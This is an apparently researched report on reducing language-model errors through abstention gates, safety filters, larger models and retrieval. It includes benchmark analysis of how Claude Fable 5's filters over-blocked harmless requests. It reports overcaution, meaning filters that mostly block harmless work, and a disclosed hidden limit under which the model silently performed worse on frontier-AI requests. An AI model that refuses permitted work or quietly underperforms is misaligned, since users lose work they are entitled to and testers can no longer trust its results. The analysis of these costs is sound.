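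*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) addresses both problems by setting the threshold with an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered questions. The simplest bound in Kotte's study requires

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) ≤ α

where *m* is the number of held-out questions answered at that threshold and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For δ = 0.1 and m = 500, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so a target of 10% requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. With fewer than about 150 answers, the margin alone exceeds 10 points and no threshold passes, even if every answer is right. Other bounds in the study need less data.

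### When the questions change

Users rarely ask the same mix of questions as a test set. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, such as from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. Before any gate, the models' average error on the new datasets was 40% to 84%, so meeting the target required withholding at least a third of the answers even with a perfect signal. The few runs that met it withheld almost every answer.

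According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the expected share of questions that get a wrong answer can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new questions, a measure of how much the two mixes differ. If one new question in ten is of a kind missing from the held-out set, a 5% limit on wrong answers can become at most 15%. This bound is little help when the new questions are entirely different, because the distance is then 100%.

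A gate can adapt if it receives feedback on which of its answers were wrong. Kotte tested a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer. When questions changed gradually, it reduced missed targets from 15 of 25 cases to 1. It did not help with the abrupt transfers, where it still missed the target in 14 of 16. A stricter monitor met the target in all 16 by withholding answers whenever it could not certify the error rate. But that monitor requires feedback on whether every answer was right, including those it withheld, and most services do not have this information.

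A guarantee about errors also doesn't ensure that the system will answer many questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, note that a gate can meet any error target by withholding nearly every answer, so they also require it to answer a minimum share of the new questions. Their procedure either certifies that the gate meets both requirements or reports that it cannot. In 1,024 simulated cases, it certified 583 when it was given the exact change in the mix of questions, but only 8 when it had to estimate the change. None of the certified cases violated its guarantee. The procedure certified nothing when they tried it on a real change, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories.

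### The same gate on models of different sizes

A larger model usually needs a less strict gate because it makes fewer errors to begin with. Kotte gives a formula for the minimum a gate must withhold. If a model's error rate without a gate is μ and the target among released answers is α, the best possible gate withholds only wrong answers until the rate reaches α. It therefore has to withhold at least

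(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte ran the same kinds of gate on six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly on tasks such as extracting names from text. On a set of news articles, the average error was 42% for Qwen2.5 3B and 24% for Qwen2.5 72B. To bring the average error of the remaining outputs down to 10%, the 3B model must withhold at least 35.6% of its outputs and the 72B model at least 15.6%.

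Real gates need to withhold many more answers than this minimum because their signals are imperfect. Kotte used only two signals for the 72-billion-parameter model, both based on token probability. On this task, their AUROC averaged about 0.54 across the other models, hardly better than chance. The lowest error target the larger model met was 25%, just above its error rate without a gate. At a target of 30%, it did not have to withhold any answers. It met these targets because it made fewer errors, and the gate contributed little.

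It is less clear whether larger models also have better signals. Farquhar and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, while P(True) seemed to improve with size. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) tested a signal based on hedging and checking in a model's written reasoning. Its AUROC rose from 0.77 for Qwen3 4B to 0.84 for gpt-oss-120b, though these models also differ in training. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* found no steady trend across the Gemma 3 family. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that calibration got worse with size on hard questions chosen so that every model had the same accuracy, but it compared only three models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

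*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that larger models tend to be less uncertain in their answers, and suggests that this makes them more credible. But lower uncertainty alone does not help a gate, which relies on wrong answers tending to be more uncertain than right ones.

The choice of signal seems to matter more for this ordering than the choice of model. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models that work with both images and text. AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across signals, but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models. The models differed much more in how many questions they could answer at a given confidence threshold, mainly because their accuracy without a gate ranged from 48% to 71%.

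## What do safety filters do to refusals, coverage and accuracy?

Safety filters reduce the number of requests a model answers but do little to make its answers more accurate, because they screen for harm rather than errors. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks are harmless, as an earlier example showed.

### Two kinds of error

A safety filter can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Its recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false-positive rate, or over-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

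Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 4%. The filter blocks 840 harmful requests and misses 160. It also blocks 4% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 39,960. Of the 40,800 requests it blocks in total, about 98% are harmless. In general, if a share π of requests are harmful, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then the harmless share of blocked requests is

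f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + rπ)

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful text than real traffic, which makes filters look more precise than they are in use. In the test set assembled for *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), 54.7% of the texts are harmful. In ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, the share is roughly 7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The table shows how the same filter would handle a million requests at each rate of harmful content.

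| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | 459,480 | 18,120 | 4% |
| 7% | 58,800 | 37,200 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 840 | 39,960 | 98% |

When harmful requests are this rare, better recall hardly changes what users experience. A filter that caught all 1,000 harmful requests would block only 160 more, while halving the false-positive rate would let through 19,980 more harmless ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the blocked requests to be harmful. False positives also account for almost all of the 4.1-percentage-point loss of coverage.

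A second check can reduce false positives. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe on Anthropic's Opus 5 reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check. Suppose that, of the requests flagged by the first check in the example, a second check confirmed 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless ones. The service would then block 798 harmful requests and 3,996 harmless ones. Recall would fall from 84% to 80%, but false positives would fall by 90%. This reduction would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

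### Are larger filters better?

Most filters are themselves language models. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open filters, ranging from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 texts. They found no significant correlation between the logarithm of a filter's size and its recall (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). They describe the relationship as inverse, although the coefficient is slightly positive. With only 14 filters, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the result does not rule out a benefit from size.

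The table shows five of the filters. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that were harmful).

| Filter | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 64% | 24% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" blocked | 4B | 84% | 46% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" allowed | 4B | 47% | 7% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77% | 31% |
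| Llama Guard | 12B | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20B | 25% | 7% |

Qwen Guard has two rows because it sorts texts into safe, unsafe and controversial. It had the highest recall of the 14 filters, 84%, only because Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a block, which also blocked almost half of the safe texts. (The 4% in the worked example is an assumption, not Qwen Guard's rate.) Allowing controversial texts would sharply lower both figures without changing any parameters. A ranking by recall alone therefore partly reflects how readily each filter blocks. But the setting does not explain all the differences in recall, because at a false-positive rate of about 7%, the 4-billion-parameter filter caught nearly twice as much as the 20-billion-parameter one.

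*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters, including several families in more than one size. The filters classified 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, and the written reasoning and final answers of four reasoning models. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three other language models. The scores are F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2PR/(P + R).

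| Family | Parameters | Requests | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B to 8B | 48% to 73% | 53% to 63% | 51% to 66% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B to 9B | 49% to 60% | 54% to 59% | 50% to 58% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B to 8B | 85% to 88% | 72% to 76% | 82% to 84% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B to 8B | 84% to 91% | 66% to 83% | 69% to 84% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B to 8B | 88% to 88% | 77% to 84% | 82% to 86% |

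The largest filter in each family beat the smallest on all three tasks, although YuFeng-XGuard's gain on requests was only 0.03 points. For PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, size helped most with judging reasoning, which was the hardest task on average.

Both results can be true because filters from different families differ in much more than size. Across all 18 filters in TRACE, the correlation between the logarithm of size and the F1 score on requests is only about 0.05, even though size helped within every family. Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85% on requests, while Llama Guard 4 with 12 billion scored 67%. Harsh and colleagues tested one filter from each family, so they could not have detected a gain within families.

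The two studies also count different things as harmful. Almost three-quarters of Harsh and colleagues' harmful texts, and all of their safe ones, come from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts. They labelled these texts harmful if an automatic toxicity score was above 0.5, so texts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 have opposite labels. A text can count as harmful for swearing alone. GPT-OSS Safeguard, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter filter, flagged only 9% of the profanity but 61% of the texts about suicide and self-harm.

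The same OpenAI filter had an F1 score of 87% on the requests in TRACE. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, that score requires a recall of at least 77%, three times the filter's recall in the other study. The filter applies a written policy that the operator supplies, so changing the policy or the test material can matter more than a large change in size.

Even a filter that does well in TRACE would block many harmless requests in real use. PolyGuard 8B, which had the highest F1 score on requests, missed 9.6% of the harmful ones and blocked 9.1% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would block about 91,000 harmless requests and 904 harmful ones in the million-request example.

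### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest, a test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A question about how to kill a Python process, for example, contains a violent word but is about stopping a program. *OR-Bench* (2024) also tests for over-refusal, using about 80,000 prompts that language models produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones.

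The over-refusal rate on a test like XSTest is usually higher than the rate in ordinary use, because most real requests do not look dangerous. XSTest is also small, with only 250 safe prompts. If a filter blocked 10 of them, the measured rate would be 4%, but the true rate on similar prompts could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

Artificial Analysis tested a range of safety filters on 7,232 prompts from XSTest, ToxicChat and a third dataset. It ran the tests in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of the filters. Some filters caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, while others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis therefore recommends choosing a filter based on which error would be worse for the service, which may be over-refusal for a consumer chatbot or missed harm for a clinical tool.

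The same filter can block too much harmless material on one test and miss too much harmful material on another. In TRACE, Wu and colleagues found severe over-refusal in both sizes of ShieldGemma, which blocked harmless material much more often than they missed harmful material. In Harsh and colleagues' test, the smaller ShieldGemma blocked only about 12% of the safe texts and missed 55% of the harmful ones. An over-refusal rate from one test is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will behave on other material.

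Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, attribute much over-refusal to filters that judge only the request. Such a filter can block a risky question that the model might have answered safely, with a warning or a refusal of its own. Li and Zhan added several existing filters to LLaVA 1.6, a model that handles text and images, and tested it on XSTest prompts paired with generated pictures. The filters substantially increased over-refusal.

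Their alternative uses small classifiers that read the model's internal activity and vote on whether its reply will be harmful. Li and Zhan report that this matched the safety of existing filters with much less over-refusal. But it requires access to the model's internals and classifiers trained for that particular model. Ordinary filters that read the finished text tend to perform worse on replies than on requests. In TRACE, their average F1 score was 76% on requests and 71% on final answers.

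### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters deliberately set to block too much. It also released the same model to a small group of approved users as Claude Mythos 5, with some filters removed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model itself rarely refused harmless requests in the areas tested, such as user wellbeing and bias. Most of the unwanted blocking that outside testers encountered came from the separate filters.

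At launch, the filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead. Developers calling the model directly got a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback. A fallback mostly preserves the system's coverage because the user still gets an answer, but it lowers the share of requests answered by the model the user chose.

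Anthropic said that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to divert, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If every session had ten requests and the filters triggered independently on each, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests. The rate also varies widely between users. Anthropic acknowledged that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could be sent to this fallback model far more often than a novelist.

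Anthropic then changed the filters several times. The model was offline from 12 June because of a US government order and returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity filter. Anthropic warned that this filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A before-and-after test supports that warning. In June, Fable 5 led APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, by 20 points, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor, which runs the test, repeated it in July, and the score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in tasks that require diagnosing faults from software logs, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that require connecting systems, it fell by only 2 points. Mercor found almost no change (43.6% and 43.3%) on APEX-Agents, a test of work in law, banking and consulting. If the underlying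 model was the same in both months, the filter is the most likely cause of this uneven drop.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Questions on the subjects that Anthropic considers most open to misuse, such as virology, still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5.

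The 85% figure measures the fall in the number of biology fallbacks. Anthropic did not publish the false-positive rate, so the remaining fallbacks could be mostly correct or mostly mistaken. Because the figure covers only biology, it also does not measure how much the share of all sessions with a fallback fell.

Fable 5.1, tested in September, had similar problems. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that the model's filters still blocked many harmless requests, often after it had begun work. In these cases, the model had typically already run four commands. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback so that a late block doesn't lose this progress. Anthropic still lists reducing false positives as a goal for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

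### What the published scores compare

Outside testers got very different results for Fable 5 depending on how they scored the questions it did not answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives two scores from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

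The lower score does not mean that Fable 5 gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions. The difference between the scores is 37.6 points, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered 37.6% of the questions in Fable 5's place. A score with a fallback is

S = (1 − d) · A + d · B

where *d* is the share of questions diverted, *A* is the first model's accuracy on the questions it kept, and *B* is the fallback's accuracy on the diverted ones. For GPQA Diamond, (1 − d) · A is 55.56% and d · B is 37.62%. In the matching row of Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Opus 4.8 scores 92.42% by itself. If it did equally well on the diverted questions, about 41% of the questions were diverted, and Fable 5 got about 94% of the others right.

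Without a fallback, Fable 5 had coverage of about 59%, selective accuracy of about 94% and accuracy of 56%. The filter cut coverage by about two-fifths without making the remaining answers noticeably more accurate. An uncertainty gate is meant to withhold wrong answers, but about nine in ten of the answers this filter withheld would probably have been right.

Two models produced the score of 93.18%, each supplying a large part of the correct answers. The score is a reasonable measure of what a user with the fallback turned on would get, but a poor measure of what Fable 5 knows. It is also within the margin of error of Opus 4.8's own score, so the test barely distinguishes the two models. The choice of scoring rule mattered little on most other subjects. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. The fallback mainly affected four tests, including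 GPQA, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, and the diverted ones were often scientific, so they may have been harder or easier for any model. Fable 5 also did part of the work on some diverted tasks before the switch. The 5.2-point gap therefore does not measure the filters' effect on the pass rate. Measuring that would require running the same tasks without the filters, which outside testers could not do because they did not have access to Mythos 5.

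The combined pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Using that share to weight the two pass rates behind the combined figure would give 21.0%, so the 35% and the two rates probably do not cover exactly the same tasks.

The table sets out what each pair of scores compares, with one further test of Fable 5.1.

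| Test | Scores | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% and 55.56% | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions, or they count as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.8% and 17.6% | Tasks Fable 5 did alone, and other tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 |
| APEX-SWE | 65.5% and 54.8% | Fable 5 before and after the change of cybersecurity filter |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5.1) | 85.02% and 79.03% | Tasks that used a fallback count normally, or as failures |

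The last pair comes from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A fallback model helped with 23 of the 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The 6-point difference equals 16 tasks, so about 16 of those 23 succeeded, compared with 211 of the other 244.

Other testers published only a blended score. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and on 9% of the questions in each of AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If the 9% had all counted as failures, its score would have been between 44% and 53%, so its lead could have been much smaller.

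Artificial Analysis also took Fable 5's high accuracy on AA-Omniscience as a sign that the model might be larger than earlier public Claude models. A size estimate based on accuracy should leave out the 9% of questions that Opus 4.8 answered.

A third option is to drop the refused tasks. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Fable 5 had refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. If those counted as zero, Fable 5's average would fall to about 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead if it did about as well on those 26 as on the rest. Dropping refusals gives the fairest comparison of how well the models do the work, but it leaves out the loss of coverage.

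Testers can record which model gave each response. In Inspect, the testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, only a block by a safety filter triggers a fallback, and the software can record the policy area behind a final refusal. Even so, scores can soon go out of date because Anthropic can adjust its filters at any time, as it did in July and August. These adjustments can change a score even if the model stays the same.

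### Why Anthropic set the filters so wide

Anthropic gives two main reasons for blocking almost all biology requests at first and narrowing the filter later. The first is that harmless and harmful work in biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The second is that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. The fallback to Opus 4.8 made the broad filter easier to justify, because Anthropic considers an answer from that model far better for the user than a refusal.

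The argument rests on how much worse one error is than the other. If a missed harm costs *H* and a needless block costs *B*, a filter should block a request when the chance that it is harmful is above

B / (B + H)

If one missed harm is as bad as 10,000 needless blocks, the filter should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. This threshold could be right even if nearly everything the filter blocks is harmless. A good fallback lowers *B*, which supports blocking even more requests. But *H* should include only the extra harm that the stronger model makes possible. If the fallback or a competitor's model would help just as much, blocking the request prevents little harm and still inconveniences the user.

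In the dispute over Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic tested the behaviour that had prompted the government's order and found that several less capable models could produce the same results. It tightened the filter anyway, which led to more false positives in ordinary coding.

Users objected most strongly to a limit they could not see. At launch, Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would, without telling users, become less effective at requests about developing frontier language models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described the reaction as a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologised within days and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

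The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had chosen hidden limits because it could target them narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible limits are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected them to block more harmless requests until its filters improved. Hidden limits, however, distort test results more than blocks do, because a tester who sees a weak answer cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the developer had restricted it.

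## Which reduces errors more, a larger model or a guardrail?

A guardrail can remove more wrong answers than a larger model does, but it usually removes many right answers too. When two systems answer a similar share of questions, limited evidence suggests that the larger model makes fewer errors, and adding a guardrail to that model lowers its errors further. Few studies vary both the model and the guardrail, and none of them cleanly isolates the effect of size.

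### Three models and four set-ups

The most direct comparison is *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, by Angelina Hintsanen, which tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 50 questions, ten in each of five conditions. In one condition, the text supplied with the question contained the answer. In the other four, the text was empty or lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, the text covered the topic but not the specific point asked about, or the model was told to answer an unanswerable question confidently. The model should answer only when the text contains the answer, so it should abstain on 40 of the 50 questions.

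Each model ran with no guardrail, with an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, with a gate, and with both the instruction and the gate. The gate combines three signals, each between 0 and 1, into a "support deficit". *A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. *P* is the overlap in wording between the answer and the answer to a rephrased question. *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

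S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

and withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. An answer therefore passes only if the three signals add up to at least 1.35.

Each cell in the table shows coverage, followed by the share of all 50 questions that the model answered wrongly. Any answer counts as wrong if the model should have abstained.

| Set-up | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 70%, 50% | 58%, 38% | 50%, 30% |
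| Gate | 44%, 24% | 40%, 20% | 38%, 18% |
| Instruction to abstain | 24%, 6% | 18%, 0% | 18%, 0% |
| Gate and instruction | 22%, 4% | 18%, 0% | 18%, 0% |

Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o cut wrong answers from 50% to 30%. Gating GPT-3.5-turbo cut them to 24%, and telling it to abstain cut them to 6%. Either guardrail on the weakest model produced fewer wrong answers than the strongest model without one.

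However, a stronger model could gain almost nothing on this test by knowing more. Judging by the counts, all three models got all ten answerable questions right without a guardrail. GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-3.5-turbo came entirely from abstaining on ten more of the 40 unanswerable questions. Because most of the questions were unanswerable, the test also favours anything that makes a model abstain. A program that always abstained would have given no wrong answers and scored 80% on the study's measure of accuracy, which counts correct abstentions. GPT-4o without a guardrail scored 70%, and the gated GPT-3.5-turbo scored 76%.

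The numbers of errors are also small. GPT-4o gave 15 wrong answers and the gated GPT-3.5-turbo gave 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results also don't show the effect of size, because OpenAI trained these models differently and has not disclosed their sizes. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sells as the cheaper version of GPT-4o, exactly matched GPT-4o when both had the instruction.

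### What the gate misses and what its formula builds in

The gate did worst when two sources disagreed. GPT-4o-mini answered all ten of these questions without a guardrail and none with the instruction. The gate released seven of the ten answers. The model tended to pick one source and repeat its claim, so its answers were stable and shared words with the supplied text.

Hintsanen reports that the signals for these answers were at least 0.67 for *A*, 0.46 for *P* and 0.26 for *C*. Even an answer with all three minimum values passes:

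S = 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26) / 3 ≈ 0.54

In that case, one of the three samples disagreed with the other two, less than half of the wording stayed the same when the question was rephrased, and only about a quarter of the content words came from the sources. None of the signals measures whether the sources contradict each other, so Hintsanen suggests adding a check for this.

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text, and counted only abstention as correct. Without a guardrail, no model abstained. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. With the gate, all three abstained on 98 to 100. Hintsanen concludes that the gate guarantees a minimum level of abstention regardless of the model's capability.

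That result follows largely from the formula. With no text, *C* is always zero, so an answer passes only if *A* + *P* reaches 1.35 out of a possible 2. If two of the three samples agree, *P* must be at least 0.68, and if none agree, no value of *P* is high enough. Many TruthfulQA questions have well-known answers, which GPT-4o could presumably have given. The test does not record how many correct answers the gate withheld.

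### The same gate on models of known size

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* comes closer to a fair test of size. It applied one gate, semantic entropy from ten samples, to Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each model, it set the most lenient threshold that could certify an error limit among the answers released. These are the average results on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using the study's exact binomial bound:

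| Model | Wrong without a gate | Answered at a 10% limit | Wrong among those | Answered at a 5% limit | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 16.3% | 52% | 8.6% | 24% | 3.8% |
| 7B | 12.5% | 83% | 9.1% | 39% | 3.7% |
| 14B | 8.8% | 100% | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter model with a gate and the 14-billion-parameter model without one had almost the same error rate among the questions they answered, 8.6% and 8.8%. But the gated model answered only half of the questions, so out of 1,000 it would give about 470 right answers and 45 wrong ones, compared with about 910 right and 90 wrong from the larger model. Which system reduced errors more depends on the measure, as it did for the gated small model and the large one that tied on the AA-Omniscience index.

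The gate withheld many correct answers because its signal was weak. A perfect gate could have reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's error rate to 8.6% by withholding about 8% of its answers. The actual gate withheld 48%, and only about a quarter of those were wrong.

The comparison depends less on the choice of measure when the larger model also has the gate. At the 5% limit, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. It answered more questions than the 3-billion-parameter model did at the 10% limit, with less than half the error rate. Larger models also answered more questions on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. With errors limited to 10%, the three sizes answered 62%, 77% and 87% of the questions, from smallest to largest.

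The absolute error rates on TriviaQA are probably too low. The study counted an answer as correct if its similarity score against the reference answer reached 0.6, which could pass a wrong answer worded much like the right one. Zhang and colleagues, who used a language model as the judge, found that 23% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers on TriviaQA were wrong even after a gate had withheld a quarter of them. The strictest setting, the 5% limit, is also less reliable for the smaller models. Across 100 random splits of the data, the study found no threshold that met this limit in 34 splits for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 7-billion one.

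Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) measured coverage, the share of questions a model could answer with at most 20% of its answers wrong. The best overall gate was kernel language entropy, a refinement of semantic entropy. With it, coverage was 25% for Qwen2-VL 2B, 48% for the 7B model and 65% for the 72B model.

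Without a gate, Qwen2-VL 2B, the smallest model, got 52% of its answers wrong. By Kotte's formula for the least a gate must withhold, even a perfect gate would have had to withhold 40% of the model's answers. The 2B model would then have answered fewer questions than the largest model did with an imperfect gate.

Size did not help in every case. With the same gate, InternVL2 answered 37% of questions at both 2 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL fell from 48% at 8 billion to 45% at 32 billion. Where larger models did better, it was mainly because they made fewer errors before the gate acted. The uncertainty signal does not necessarily improve with size. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy on one set of questions was 0.83, 0.82 and 0.84 for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

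### Giving the model better evidence

Retrieval can reduce errors without a larger model or a filter. It supplies evidence before the model answers, so the model can correctly answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, while a filter can only withhold the wrong answers.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested five models on 50 questions about the German clinical guideline on mouth cancer. Each model answered with and without the five most relevant passages from the guideline. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, which the study defines as claims that are invented or contradict established knowledge.

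| Model | Parameters | Answers with a hallucination, without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24B | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS | 120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685B | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | not published | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |

Across the five models, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4% when the models could retrieve the guideline. The smallest model had 2 flagged answers out of 50 with the guideline, while the largest model of known size had 13 without it. For these questions, access to the right document mattered far more than the choice of model. Larger models were not always more accurate without retrieval, since the 24-billion-parameter model did better than those with 80 and 120 billion.

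Accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. Vollmer and colleagues caution that these two stronger models started near the top of the scale and had little room to improve. Their smaller gains therefore do not show that strong models use evidence less.

The size of the drop in hallucinations depends on the judge. Vollmer and colleagues had planned for human experts to judge the answers without knowing which ones used retrieval, but the experts could tell 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. The automated judge may have detected the same differences. It was also much stricter than the experts had been in an earlier round, when they flagged only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval. Still, the drop was large in all five models, and on 25 further questions the hallucination rate fell from 32% to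 1%.

All of these questions had answers in the guideline, and the search found the right passage 92% of the time. Retrieval is less helpful when the documents do not contain the answer. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o-mini without a guardrail answered three of the ten questions for which the text covered the right topic but lacked the answer. A system with retrieval may therefore still need an instruction to abstain or a gate.

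### Why the effects do not simply add

A larger model and a gate often remove the same errors. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-3.5-turbo gave 25 wrong answers. Replacing it with GPT-4o cut that number by 10, and adding a gate instead cut it by 13. GPT-4o with a gate gave 9 wrong answers, not the 2 expected if the effects added up, because GPT-4o already abstained on many of the questions where the gate would have withheld an answer, and both models kept answering when sources conflicted.

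Improving the model can also weaken the gate's signal. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer more accurately, then gated them. At equal coverage, this training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but sometimes the error rate rose. When a semantic-entropy gate released only 15% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to Google search questions, 20% of those answers were wrong before the training and 37% after it. The model had become more accurate overall, but its confidence had become a poorer guide to which answers were right. A probe refitted after the training avoided this problem, and the error rate fell from 28% to 24%.

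This training did not change the models' size, but the same thing could happen when a developer switches to a larger model. The developer needs to recalibrate any threshold or probe that worked on the old model for the new one.

Safety filters also depend on the model whose answers they check. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on eight language models' answers to harmful requests. Each filter judged the same answer twice, once with only the user's request for context and once with harmless Wikipedia passages added. Adding passages changed about 8% of the filters' verdicts on answers and about 11% of their verdicts on requests.

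How often a filter's verdict changed varied widely with the model that wrote the answer. Answers from Gemma 7B led to the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most for gpt-oss-20b, so a developer who replaces the answering model cannot assume that a filter will behave as it did before. Adding retrieval may reduce false statements while making the safety filter less consistent.

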